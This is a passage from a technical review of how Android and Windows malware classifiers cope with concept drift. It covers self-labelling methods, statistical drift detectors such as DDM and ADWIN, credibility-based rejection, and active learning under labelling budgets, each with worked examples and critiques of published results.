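| Before the update | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After the update | 0.13 | −0.67 | −0.47 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

The second app belongs to the same malware family but has no advertising library. Two other models are ageing for this app and the remaining two disagree, so the PA model's vote decides the label that both ageing models learn. The PA model would have correctly voted malicious before the update but now votes benign, so the error that corrupted one model causes two more to learn the wrong label.

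Capping the size of updates delays this process. Under PA-I with C = 0.1, each wrong update would lower the second app's score by 0.2. The model would classify that app as benign only after four wrong updates, but a new family can easily contain enough apps to cause them.

PA's guarantees bound the loss on the labels the algorithm receives, so they don't protect against wrong pseudo-labels. Once all five models classify a malware family as benign, its pseudo-labels match their predictions. The measured loss is then low even though the malware goes undetected, and the pool's own data contains no sign of the mistake.

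This may explain why DroidEvolver can seem stable for a long time and then fail. In *Transcending Transcend* (2020), Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues tested it on their own dataset. Detection was mediocre, but the pseudo-labels kept it fairly steady until the last four months, which a shorter test would have missed. Performance then deteriorated as poor pseudo-labels fed back into the models, which had difficulty recovering.

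### Choosing which verdicts to trust

Later methods try to keep wrong pseudo-labels out of the training data. *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) replaces the pool with a neural network that is retrained every month. It takes a random sample of the files that the network classifies as malicious with a probability above a threshold, including many uncertain ones. It then picks an equal number of files classified as benign, starting with the most confident predictions. Each training batch contains equal numbers of pseudo-labeled files and files with true labels from the original training set.

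The selection is asymmetric because drift mostly makes detectors miss malware, while false alarms remain rare. An uncertain malicious verdict is therefore likely to be right, and the file may be the kind of new malware that the network needs to learn. The LAMDA results support the claim about drift, since the detector there missed more malware every few years without raising more false alarms.

Even so, the argument depends on the share of malware. With 10% malware, as in the earlier table, false alarms on just 5% of benign files are enough to make about a third of the malicious labels wrong. MORPH's Windows test covered 22 months and almost 1.4 million files, but 53% of them were malicious. *ADAPT*, which shares two authors with *MORPH*, later described MORPH's false positive rates as high. MORPH did better than DroidEvolver and DroidEvolver++, and when Alam and colleagues combined its own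 labels with analysts' labels, the analysts had to provide fewer.

*ADAPT* keeps the monthly schedule but sets a separate confidence threshold for each class and adjusts both as the data change. On two Android datasets, the models were consistently less confident about malware than about benign apps. A single high threshold would therefore have discarded much of the malware and left the new training data with a larger share of benign apps than the stream.

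To make the confidence scores more reliable, ADAPT also adds altered copies of the training files and uses mixup, which blends pairs of examples along with their labels. For example, a blend of 70% of a malicious vector and 30% of a benign one gets the label 0.7. Training on these intermediate labels helps keep the model from giving every file a score near 0 or 1. The model trains on the altered and blended examples together with the original labelled files and the current month's pseudo-labelled ones.

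The original files act as an anchor that DroidEvolver lacks, because DroidEvolver's models keep only their weights. ADAPT's decision trees are retrained from scratch every month, so a wrong pseudo-label from March affects April's trees but persists only if those trees make the same mistake. ADAPT's neural networks are more exposed to wrong pseudo-labels because they continue from their previous weights.

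ADAPT improved both kinds of model and outperformed competing methods that learn from unlabelled files on five datasets: two of Android apps, two of Windows programs and one of PDF files. This is broader support than DroidEvolver had. However, these comparisons do not show that a detector can work for years without analysts, and the ADAPT paper presents pseudo-labels as an interim measure while true labels are delayed.

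### Small steps and sudden jumps

Both MORPH and ADAPT assume that new files differ only a little from those of the previous month. For example, two tight clusters of files, one malicious and one benign, might lie on opposite sides of a circle, with the classifier's boundary halfway between them. If the clusters rotate by 40 degrees a month, every file is still on the correct side when the classifier labels it, and retraining on those labels moves the boundary by 40 degrees too. After three months the clusters have moved 120 degrees, and the classifier has made no mistakes. If they move 120 degrees in a single month, the classifier mislabels every file, and retraining on those labels reinforces the errors.

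*ADAPT* checked whether malware drifts gradually by measuring how far each month's files lay from the training data in the first test year of two Android datasets. The distances gradually increased. However, each distance covers the whole month's files, so it can grow smoothly even when individual families, such as Dnotua, arrive suddenly. Self-labelling is better suited to known families that change slowly.

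*LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) allows for a larger gap between old and new files by training on both before assigning any pseudo-labels. It converts each Windows program into a small greyscale image, with bytes as pixels, and trains a network to split each image into two internal descriptions. The first should contain what old and new files have in common. It must predict the labels of the old files while preventing a second network from identifying which period a file comes from. The other description should contain as little as possible, but the two together must be enough to reconstruct the image. Together, these two requirements force the first description to keep information about the new files even though they have no labels.

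The network then labels the new files. LFreeDA discards files that were labeled with low confidence or look unusual for their predicted class. This filtering improved accuracy by an average of 14% and kept more than 55% of the files. A final classifier learns from the old files and the remaining new ones. It can use control-flow graphs, which describe a program better than images but are often too large for the first network.

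Li and Bertino tested LFreeDA on monthly collections of Windows files from March to December 2024. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared in the month before. LFreeDA improved accuracy by up to 12.6% and F1 by up to 11.1% compared with no adaptation. Its accuracy came within 4%, and its F1 within 3.4%, of classifiers trained with true labels for the new files, and it matched an earlier method that received 300 such labels.

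These are good results over ten months, but the task is easier than DroidEvolver's. In the monthly routine that Li and Bertino describe, analysts have already labelled the earlier months, and only the latest files lack labels. LFreeDA would then have to go one month without new labels, compared with five years for DroidEvolver.

LFreeDA also assumes that old and new files belong to the same set of classes. This is no problem when the classes are malicious and benign, but a classifier that names families cannot label a new family correctly. LFreeDA worked best with at least 244 new files per class, and it did worse than the method with a few true labels on a dataset where some classes were very small. A family that has just appeared is also likely to have few files.

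A detector can also learn from new files without labelling them for that step. *MADCAT* (Roh, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) updates the part of an Android detector that turns apps into internal features. It trains that part on a small, balanced set of new apps, using a task whose answers come from the apps themselves. This avoids training directly on wrong verdicts, but it provides no new evidence about which apps are malicious.

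### Malware that looks benign

All these methods depend on new malware resembling old malware more than it resembles benign software, but malware authors have an obvious reason to make their files look benign. *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments* (Pendlebury, 2021) describes adversarial examples as malicious files that still do harm but that a detector classifies as benign with high confidence, and it demonstrates a practical way to produce them for Android. Such a file may lie very close to the old data, but among the benign files.

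Malware that is confidently classified as benign is the worst case for self-labelling because the safeguards select it for training. MORPH first selects the files with the most confident benign verdicts. In ADAPT, such malware passes the benign threshold, and in LFreeDA it can also look typical of its predicted class. DroidEvolver may retrain the only model that still detects the malware. If that model classifies the app as malicious but with an unusually low score, DroidEvolver treats the model as ageing and updates it with the benign label from the other models.

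A detector that updates on its own labels may learn to accept files similar to malware it has wrongly labeled benign. This can happen even if the malware's author only wanted the file to evade detection and, unlike in deliberate poisoning, had no plan to influence later versions of the detector. Collecting more of these files does not help, since each one gets the same wrong label. Correcting the error requires evidence from outside the classifier, such as an analyst's report or a victim's complaint.

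## Detecting that a stream has changed

A team that retrains on a fixed schedule does unnecessary work when little has changed and reacts late to a sudden change. A drift detector should avoid both problems by signalling when retraining is worthwhile. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) informally describes a drift detector as a binary classifier that takes a number of examples from the stream and outputs whether the distribution has changed. Some detectors use the malware classifier's errors, which requires true labels, while others use only the files or the classifier's scores. Deciding whether a single file is unfamiliar is a separate task.

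### Watching the error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM). It estimates the classifier's error rate p as the share of errors among the i files so far. The standard deviation of this estimate is

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

In a stable stream, p falls or levels off as the classifier learns, and s shrinks as files accumulate. DDM stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest, called p_min and s_min, and compares the current values with them:

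warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2s_min

alarm: p + s ≥ p_min + 3s_min

After a warning, DDM starts storing files. If an alarm follows, DDM trains a new classifier on the stored files alone and replaces the old one. If the error rate drops instead, DDM treats the warning as false.

Suppose the minimum occurs after 1,000 files, with an error rate of 5%. Then s_min is 0.69 percentage points, so the warning level is 6.4% and the alarm level is 7.1%. After 500 more files, s is about 0.6 points, so the alarm comes if the overall error rate has reached about 6.4%. Since the first 1,000 files contained 50 errors, the error rate in the last 500 would have to be roughly 9.3%.

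DDM reacts more slowly after a long stable period because it averages over all files since the last alarm. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 10% after 1,000 files, DDM raises the alarm about 390 files later, compared with about 960 if the jump comes after 10,000 files. The new classifier may also have little training data, since it learns from the files stored between the warning and the alarm. In the first example, the warning comes about 160 files after the jump, so about 230 files are stored. If 10% of files are malware, only about 23 of those are malicious.

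Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams, with 1,000 examples for each version of the concept and equal numbers in both classes. On one stream, it reduced a neural network's final error from 35.1% to 0.2%. A perceptron benefited much less, probably because it already adapts after each mistake, and its error stayed the same or rose slightly on four of the streams. On real census data from a single point in time, DDM correctly raised no alarm.

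### EDDM and ADWIN

The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) counts the files between one error and the next, to catch gradual drift sooner. It tracks the average distance d and its standard deviation s, and divides d + 2s by its highest value so far, as the Menelaus software library does. The default settings in R Documentation's *Adapted Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) method* produce a warning when this ratio falls below 0.95 and an alarm when it falls below 0.90, after at least 30 errors. These limits are narrow compared with random variation. At a constant error rate of 5%, errors are 20 files apart on average, but the average over 30 errors typically varies by about 18%.

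Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a window of recent results that adjusts its own length. Their algorithm, ADWIN, records 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. It tries different ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, and compares the error rates of the two parts. The threshold for the difference is

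ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

If the difference reaches the threshold ε for any cut, ADWIN discards the oldest results and repeats the test until the difference for every cut is below its threshold. The window therefore shrinks after a change and grows while the stream is stable, which makes the estimates more precise.

The number δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, and the n inside the logarithm compensates for testing many cuts. The value of m depends mostly on the smaller part, so a few new results can trigger an alarm only if they differ greatly from the old ones. Bifet and Gavaldà proved bounds on the rates of both false and missed alarms. They also gave a version that saves memory by storing results in groups.

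ADWIN needs stronger evidence of a change than DDM does. For the stream with 5% errors in 1,000 files and 9.3% in the next 500, m is 333. With δ = 0.002, ADWIN detects a change only if the error rates differ by 15 percentage points, and they differ by 4.3. A less strict threshold, which takes the variance of the errors into account, still requires about 10 points. DDM raises an alarm on this stream, but it does not correct for repeating its test after every file, so it is more likely to raise false alarms.

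### Rare malware and late labels

When malware is rare, recall can fall sharply with little change in the overall error rate. If 10% of files are malware, a fall in recall from 90% to 60% quadruples missed malware from 1% to 4% of all files, but raises the error rate by only 3 percentage points. If the error rate was 5% after 1,000 files, DDM needs just over 1,000 more files to raise an alarm, and the classifier misses about 40 malicious files meanwhile. ADWIN, even with the less strict threshold, would need nearly 6,000 files on each side of the change. If 1% of files are malware, the same fall in recall raises the error rate by 0.3 points, and DDM can be expected never to raise an alarm.

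A classifier's error rate can fall while it misses more malware. On the LAMDA data, Haque and colleagues' best classifier was missing half of the malware within three years, but it also flagged fewer benign apps. If 1% of apps were malicious, its overall error rate, which DDM and ADWIN monitor, would have dropped from 2.7% to 2.4%.

One remedy is to give both classes equal weight. In *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models*, Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023) monitor the average of recall and the share of benign apps classified correctly. A fall in recall from 90% to 60% lowers this average by 15 points, however rare malware is. But recall is estimated only from malicious files, so the average becomes noisy when there are few of them.

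Late labels delay all these methods. On a stream of 390 apps a day, like the one used to test DroidOL, DDM could detect the jump from 5% to 10% in about a day if every label arrived immediately. If labels take a month, the alarm comes a month later, after the outdated model has classified nearly 12,000 more apps. If analysts can label only 80 apps a day, collecting 390 labels takes about five days. Cloudera Fast Forward's *Concept Drift* lists the need for many labels immediately among the limitations that often keep this approach from being used in practice.

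Early antivirus votes are a poor substitute for confirmed labels. If the antivirus engines miss the same new malware family as the classifier, their votes match the classifier's wrong verdicts and the measured error rate stays low.

### Drift detectors that need no labels

A drift detector can instead compare new files with old ones directly. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a measure of how similar two feature vectors are:

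k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ)

This equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for very different ones. The scale σ is typically the median distance between files. MMD then combines three averages:

MMD² = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. If the average within each batch is 0.5 and the average between them is 0.3, MMD² is 0.4. To check whether such a value could be due to chance, the test shuffles the files between the batches many times and recalculates MMD² each time. It signals drift if very few shuffles give a value at least as large as the original.

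Clustering offers a different comparison. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, sort files into clusters and measure how compact and well separated the clusters are. For each file, let a be the average distance to the other files in its cluster and b the average distance to the files in the nearest other cluster. The file's silhouette coefficient is

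(b − a) / max(a, b)

A file with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6. Mishra and Stamp divide the stream into batches of 50 files, cluster each pair of neighbouring batches, and signal drift when the average coefficient changes by more than 0.05 from one pair to the next. This method can miss steady drift, because if every batch differs from the previous one in the same way and by the same amount, each pair forms similar clusters and the coefficient hardly changes.

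For a linear classifier, margin density drift detection (MD3) tracks the share of files that score between −1 and 1, which would cause a passive-aggressive update whichever label they had. If the share moves too far from its usual value, MD3 signals possible drift and requests some labels to check whether accuracy has fallen. New malware with few familiar features tends to score near zero, which increases the share. MD3 does not count malware that scores below −1 in this share, which gives malware authors a way to avoid detection.

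### Alarms over harmless change

MMD and clustering respond to changes in P(x), the mix of files, whether or not these changes affect the classifier's verdicts. If many developers add the same new advertising library to their apps, the feature vectors change but the correct labels do not. In Chen and colleagues' Android data, new strings kept appearing, yet a regularly retrained classifier did just as well without them. A test on the full set of strings would have signalled drift repeatedly. Larger batches make this worse because, with enough files, a statistical test can detect differences too small to matter.

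In malware detection, most of this change probably comes from benign software. Molina-Coronado and colleagues grouped apps by how often they call each Android API function and found that benign apps showed new behaviour more often than malicious ones. Benign apps are also far more common, so they dominate any comparison of unlabelled files. But Chow, Kan and colleagues' oracle experiments suggested that changes in benign apps reduce accuracy less than changes in malware do.

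MD3 avoids some of these alarms. If the classifier gives the advertising library no weight, adding it to an app doesn't change the app's score. MD3 may still raise an alarm when benign apps become harder to classify, but it then requests labels, which can prevent unnecessary retraining.

Conversely, the correct verdicts can change while P(x) stays the same. MMD, clustering and margin density then stay the same too, so detecting the change requires labels.

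### Tests on malware families

Mishra and Stamp tested their method on 23,380 malware samples from the five largest families in KronoDroid, a dataset of dated Android apps. They trained four types of classifier to distinguish one family from another, using the first half of a batch together with samples from the other family, and tested them on the second half. They trained some classifiers only on the first batch, some on every batch, and some only on batches that followed an alarm.

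Retraining only after alarms lowered accuracy by less than 1% on average compared with retraining on every batch, and it reduced the number of trained models from 423 to 256 (39%). The reduction ranged from 31% for the family Malap to 49% for Boxer. It was modest because the silhouette coefficient signalled drift in about three batches out of five.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* extended this experiment to all 20 ordered pairs of the five families and compared three label-free methods. Besides clustering and MMD, it tested a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around most of the files in a batch. The method signals drift when the ratio of files outside the boundary to files inside it changes by more than a set amount. The results for a small neural network were:

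| Retraining policy | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| After an MMD alarm | 93.8% | 69% |
| After a clustering alarm | 94.8% | 58% |
| After a one-class SVM alarm | 94.9% | 65% |
| Every batch | 96.7% | None |

The one-class SVM also needed the least computing time, because it learns a new boundary only after an alarm. It was slightly more accurate than MMD, possibly because MMD reacts to more changes that do not affect the classifier.

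The results are an optimistic estimate of how well such drift detectors would work in practice. The researchers tried between 100 and 540 settings for each method and chose good compromises between accuracy and savings after seeing the test results. A company would have to choose its settings before seeing the next drift. The researchers also tuned the classifiers on the test files and describe the outcome as an upper bound.

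Neither study included benign files. A drift detector that monitors one malware family at a time is not exposed to the constant change in benign apps, which is the most likely source of needless alarms. It also requires new files to be sorted by family, so in practice someone would have to identify the family before the method could run without labels.

### Drift detectors with online learners

*Fast & Furious* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2022) tested drift detectors on streams containing both malware and benign apps. The data came from the Drebin collection (about 4% malware) and some 284,000 AndroZoo apps (about 25% malware), ordered by the date VirusTotal first received each app. Both classifiers, an adaptive random forest and a linear classifier trained by SGD, learned from each app as soon as they had classified it.

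Ceschin and colleagues compared two responses to an alarm. One was to update the classifier on the recent apps and keep its features. The other was to rebuild the list of features from those apps as well and train a new classifier from scratch. The list contained the 100 most frequent words in each type of data, such as permissions or API calls. ADWIN gave the best results overall in the main experiment. The table compares its F1 scores with those of classifiers and feature lists rebuilt every month on all earlier apps:

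| Policy | Drebin, forest | Drebin, linear | AndroZoo, forest | AndroZoo, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| ADWIN, same features | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| ADWIN, new features | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The alarms may not have caused the improvement, because the classifiers with ADWIN also received a correct label after every app, while the monthly ones waited up to a month for new information. On the Drebin data, the linear classifier had almost the same F1 score with 14 alarms from ADWIN (0.887) as with one alarm from KSWIN (0.885), which compares the newest results with older ones in a fixed-length window. Most of this classifier's improvement therefore seems to come from continuous updates.

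The large gap on AndroZoo is also partly due to how the figures are calculated. The monthly figures are averages over months, so a month with few malicious apps counts as much as a month with many, whereas the ADWIN figures are calculated over the whole stream at once.

Ceschin and colleagues conclude that a classifier needs new features as well as new weights. Chen and colleagues found no such need, but they kept 20,000 features. Ceschin and colleagues used about 1,000, so a few missing words could matter much more in their experiment. Rebuilding the features also meant discarding the old classifier, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The benefit was large only for the forest on AndroZoo. On the same dataset with KSWIN, the linear classifier's F1 was 0.67 with rebuilding and 0.72 without it.

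The choice of drift detector mattered more. For the forest on AndroZoo with unchanged features, EDDM raised 118 alarms and the F1 score was 0.40, while DDM raised 14 and the score was 0.71. When Ceschin and colleagues rebuilt a version of DroidEvolver with three models, at least one model signalled drift on every app, so they checked for drift only every 500 apps. Chance alone would produce signals almost as often. If each model's indicator falls outside its accepted range for 60% of apps even without drift, and the three are independent, at least one indicator will be out of range for 94% of apps.

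Hussain and Muzaffar (2025), in *Online Learning-Based Android Malware Detection Using API Call Graphs and Drift Detection*, included PA in a similar test. Their stream contained 16,208 apps from 2019 to 2021, half of them malicious, with short sequences of API calls as features. They paired four online learners with five drift detectors and reset the learner after every alarm. The table gives each learner's average accuracy without a drift detector and the number of alarms from three of the five:

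| Learner | Accuracy | DDM alarms | EDDM alarms | ADWIN alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 95.4% | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| PA | 94.0% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows with the stream) | 87.1% | 5 | 18 | 7 |
| Adaptive random forest | 76.8% | 5 | 18 | 6 |

PA and SGD did best when no alarm reset them, and unnecessary resets lowered their final accuracy. The Hoeffding tree improved slightly with drift detectors, to between 88% and 89%. A linear learner can correct outdated weights one file at a time, which is easier than repairing a tree built on an outdated split. A reset also erases everything PA has learned about families that have not changed. The stream was easy for both the learners and the drift detectors, though, because the classes were equal in size and labels arrived immediately.

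More generally, according to *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress*, a method that resets a classifier can improve its accuracy without detecting change. If neighbouring examples tend to have the same label, for instance, a classifier that restarts often and learns only from the latest examples can do well even when there is no drift. A convincing test would therefore compare the method with resets at random or regular times.

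### Is detection better than a fixed schedule?

Molina-Coronado and colleagues made the most direct comparison of scheduled and alarm-triggered retraining on data with a realistic share of malware. They trained Drebin, MaMaDroid and a third Android detector, DroidDet, on apps from 2012 and tested them on apps from 28 quarters between 2013 and 2019, with 30 malicious and 300 benign apps in each quarter. They retrained one version of each detector every quarter on all the apps so far. They retrained another version only when the Page-Hinkley test raised an alarm. This test adds up how far each quarter's score falls below the average of earlier quarters, and it raised an alarm when the total exceeded 2 percentage points.

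The test triggered seven retrainings for Drebin and MaMaDroid and eight for DroidDet, instead of the 28 in a quarterly schedule. Performance was 2.3% lower on average than with quarterly retraining, but far better than with no retraining. These results do not show that the alarms came at the right times. With only 30 malicious apps per quarter, measured recall varies by 5 or 6 points by chance even if true recall stays at 90%. The monitored score then varies by nearly 3 points, which is more than the shortfall needed to trigger an alarm. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce six or seven alarms in 28 quarters.

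Retraining once a year would also have required only about seven retrainings, but Molina-Coronado and colleagues did not test such a schedule. Neither did the two studies of malware families, which compared retraining after an alarm only with retraining on every batch or not at all. These results show that retraining less often can work nearly as well, but not that retraining when a drift detector raises an alarm works better than retraining on a fixed schedule.

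*Fast & Furious* also leaves the question open. On AndroZoo, ADWIN triggered 50 rebuilds of the forest in a little over three years, more than one a month, so it did not reduce retraining. When Ceschin and colleagues repeated their experiment from ten different starting points, the forest with scheduled retraining beat every version with a drift detector on the Drebin data, but was again far worse on AndroZoo. KSWIN replaced ADWIN as the best drift detector, so the ranking of detectors also depended on where the stream began.

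Detection should have the greatest advantage over scheduled retraining when long stable periods end in sudden changes, as when the Dnotua family became common in early 2017. Monthly retraining would respond to such a change about two weeks late on average, and yearly retraining about six months late. If software changes at a steady rate, a regular schedule works nearly as well as detection. In both cases, retraining has to wait for labels, so an early alarm doesn't help much if the labels for the new files are months away.

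The savings also depend on the type of drift detector. DDM, ADWIN and the Page-Hinkley test need a steady supply of labels even when nothing changes, so they save only training time. This matters very little for a malware detector that retrains as quickly as Drebin, but it may matter more to a company that has to test every new model before releasing it. Label-free methods could also save analysts' time, because files would need labels only after an alarm, but they are the most likely to react to harmless change.

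Retraining after an alarm also requires enough new data. When Molina-Coronado and colleagues retrained three detectors every quarter, the detectors' average score was 0.70 using only the latest 100 apps, 0.79 using the latest 1,000, and 0.80 using all of them. DDM learns only from files stored since the warning, which would often leave a malware classifier with too few examples. Keeping the older files and adding new ones is safer, but an alarm about the whole stream does not indicate which new files analysts should label.

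## Flagging unfamiliar files and choosing which to label

Other methods score each new file by how poorly it fits the classifier's training data. A team can then withhold a doubtful verdict, which researchers call rejection, or send the file to an analyst for labelling.

### Credibility and confidence

The classifier's own probability for its verdict can fail to identify an unfamiliar file. The probabilities of the known classes always add up to 1, so a file unlike anything in the training data can still get a high probability for whichever class it resembles slightly more. Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues presented in 2017, instead scores a file by comparing it with earlier members of the class the classifier chose. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues developed a faster version, Transcendent, in *Transcending Transcend*.

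Both systems need a nonconformity measure, a number that is higher the less a file resembles a given class. They compare the new file with calibration files, whose labels are known, and calculate a p-value for each class:

p = (calibration files in the class with at least the new file's nonconformity) / (all calibration files in the class)

Credibility is the p-value for the predicted class, so a low value means that the file is unusual for that class. Confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class, so a low value means that another class also fits.

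With a linear classifier, the score itself can measure nonconformity, since low scores are unusual for malware and high scores are unusual for benign files. Suppose ten malicious calibration files score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4. Of ten benign calibration files, eight score below zero and two are misclassified, with scores of 0.3 and 0.6. A new app scores 0.45, so it is classified as malicious. Two of the ten malicious files score no higher than the app, so its credibility is 0.2. One of the ten benign files scores at least as high, so the p-value for the benign class is 0.1 and the confidence is 0.9.

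To set a rejection threshold, developers calculate the credibility of verdicts they can check. In the example, comparing each malicious file with the other nine gives values of 0, 0.11, 0.22, 0.33 and so on up to 1. The two benign files wrongly called malicious have credibilities of 0.1 and 0.3. A higher threshold removes more errors but also more correct verdicts:

| Threshold | Correct malicious verdicts kept | Wrong malicious verdicts kept | New app |
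|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | Kept |
| 0.15 | 8 | 1 | Kept |
| 0.35 | 6 | 0 | Rejected |

Transcendent uses a separate threshold for each class. It tries random combinations of thresholds and chooses the one with the highest F1 score on the accepted files while rejecting less than 15% of all files.

The original Transcend retrained the classifier once for every training file, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on Barbero and colleagues' data. One version of Transcendent sets aside a single group of calibration files and needed 11.5 hours. Another divides the training data into ten parts and trains ten classifiers, each calibrated on the part left out of its training. The ten classifiers vote on whether to accept a verdict. This version took 36.6 hours of processor time, but the classifiers can train in parallel.

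### What rejection achieves

Barbero and colleagues applied Transcendent to Drebin's classifier, training on apps from 2014 and testing on the next four years. Without rejection, the AUT was 0.48 for the ten-part version and 0.44 for the version with one calibration group. On the accepted files, it rose to 0.95 and 0.76. Rejecting files by thresholds on the classifier's probabilities instead gave only 0.53 and 0.39. The gap is surprising because a linear classifier's probability and credibility should rank files with the same verdict in the same order. With one calibration group, at least, the advantage probably comes from where the thresholds were set.

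The AUT for accepted files leaves out the hardest cases, which someone still has to review. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average, well within the estimated capacity of 80 reviews a day. But the dataset contained only about 140 apps a day. If 10,000 arrived a day, rejecting 15% would leave 1,500 for review.

In two of the three versions tested, the F1 score on the rejected files was zero. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the classifier would have misclassified all of these files. The score supports this only for the malware, because F1 ignores correctly classified benign files. Some of the rejections may therefore have been unnecessary.

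### CADE and learned distances

Transcend depends on a good measure of nonconformity, and simple distances become less informative when files have thousands of features. Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE* (2021), therefore train a neural network to learn a distance from labelled examples. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses each feature vector into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. CADE adds a contrastive loss, which depends on the distance d between two compressed files:

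same class: d²

different classes: max(0, m − d)²

Training pulls files of the same class together and pushes different classes apart until they are at least m from each other.

CADE then averages the members of each class to find its centre. Because some classes are more spread out than others, it also calculates the median distance from the centre and the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much those distances vary. A new file's score for a class is

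|distance to the centre − median distance| / MAD

CADE flags the file if this score exceeds 3.5 for every class. Suppose a malware family has a median distance of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.2. A file at distance 2.0 scores 5, which is above the threshold for that family. If the MAD were 0.5, the same file would score 2 and CADE would not flag it. Analysts start with the flagged files that lie farthest from their nearest centre.

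CADE also helps analysts see why a file is unusual by looking for a small set of features that, if changed to match a typical member of the nearest class, would bring the file close to that class's centre. One FakeDoc sample lay closest to the GingerMaster family, and many of the features CADE selected concerned text messages. This is consistent with outside reports that FakeDoc signs victims up for paid services by text message.

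In the main malware test, Yang and colleagues took 3,317 samples from eight Android families and withheld each family from training in turn. CADE detected samples from the withheld family with an average F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend. On Windows malware from the security company Blue Hexagon, its F1 was 0.95 with ten known families and 160 new ones, but 0.87 with 15 known families. The false alarms were mainly unusual members of known families, which an analyst might still want to see.

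These malware tests included no benign files. In a smaller experiment that included them, Yang and colleagues trained a detector on the Drebin collection and tested it on another collection, Marvin, where its F1 score was 0.70. Retraining with 100 labelled files raised the score to 0.91 when CADE selected the files and 0.71 when Transcend did. However, joining two collections exaggerates drift. By Barbero and colleagues' measure, the malware in these two collections differed almost four times as much as malware from different periods of their own dataset.

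*Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) also objects that CADE's autoencoder can miss changes in the patterns the malware classifier relies on, because the two are separate.

### The labelling budget

Analysts can examine only a small fraction of new files. Haque and colleagues put the number of new Android malware samples at over 300,000 a month, and *DRMD* cites an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to Google Play each day. A company that reviews 80 files a day could label about 0.8% of either stream.

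Active learning tries to spend this budget on the most useful files. Most experiments follow a monthly cycle:

1. The detector classifies the month's files and gives each one an uncertainty score.
2. Analysts label the files with the highest scores, up to the budget.
3. Developers add these files to the training set and retrain the detector.
4. The new detector classifies the next month's files.

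The simplest score is 1 minus the probability the classifier assigns to its verdict, so analysts label the files closest to its decision boundary. Researchers call this uncertainty sampling.

Typical experiments allow 50 to 400 labels a month, while 80 reviews a day would provide about 2,400. But the test streams are also much smaller. APIGraph has about 3,800 apps a month, so 50 labels cover 1.3% of them and 400 cover over 10%. The results with 50 labels are therefore closest to what a company could achieve on a full stream. Even these results are optimistic, because the labels come from settled antivirus votes.

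### Treating all malware as related

CADE treats two malware families as being as different from each other as either is from benign software. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) found in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* that this causes problems when most apps are benign. In one illustration, a CADE-style network placed about half the samples of a new family in or near the benign region.

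They therefore use a hierarchical loss with three levels of similarity. For two apps at distance d, the loss is

same malware family: d

both benign, or malware from different families: max(0, d − m)

one malicious and one benign: max(0, 2m − d)

This gathers all malware in one region, with each family in a tighter group inside it, and keeps benign apps at least 2m away. A new family is then more likely to land near other malware. The network that learns these positions is trained together with the classifier that uses them, which avoids CADE's separation of the two.

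To choose apps for labelling, Chen, Ding and Wagner treat the classifier's verdict as the true label and calculate how badly it fits the nearest training apps. They call the result a pseudo-loss:

average of max(0, d − m) over neighbours with the predicted label
+ average of max(0, 2m − d) over neighbours with the other label
+ λ × the classification loss for the predicted label

The weight λ keeps the last term on a similar scale to the others. Suppose m = 1 and the classifier predicts that an app is benign. If its benign neighbours are at distance 1.2 and its malicious ones at 1.3, the distance terms add up to 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. If all its neighbours are benign and closer than 1, these terms are zero. An app far from all known software gets a high score even if its neighbours all have the same label.

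Chen, Ding and Wagner trained on APIGraph apps from 2012 and chose their settings on the first half of 2013. The table gives average F1 scores from July 2013 to December 2018, with a linear SVM for comparison:

| Labels a month | SVM, uncertainty sampling | SVM, CADE's choices | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.877 | 0.717 | 0.892 |
| 100 | 0.884 | 0.822 | 0.904 |
| 200 | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.927 |
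| 400 | 0.890 | 0.855 | 0.935 |

With 50 labels, the more complicated method beat a linear classifier with the simplest selection rule by only 1.5 points. With 200 labels, it reduced the share of missed malware from 14.1% to 9.4%. CADE chose less useful apps than uncertainty sampling at every budget, so its success in finding new families did not carry over to a stream of mostly benign apps.

Most of the improvement came from the new classifier rather than from how it chose apps to label. With 200 labels, the hierarchical classifier scored 0.915 with ordinary uncertainty sampling, 0.910 with Transcendent's credibility and 0.927 with the pseudo-loss. Chen, Ding and Wagner continue training from the previous month's weights because newly labelled apps can make up less than 1% of the training set and would have little influence if training started afresh.

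Scoring a new app with the pseudo-loss requires access to the training apps. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* describes this as a storage and security problem for detectors that run on local machines.

### Learning from the files nobody labels

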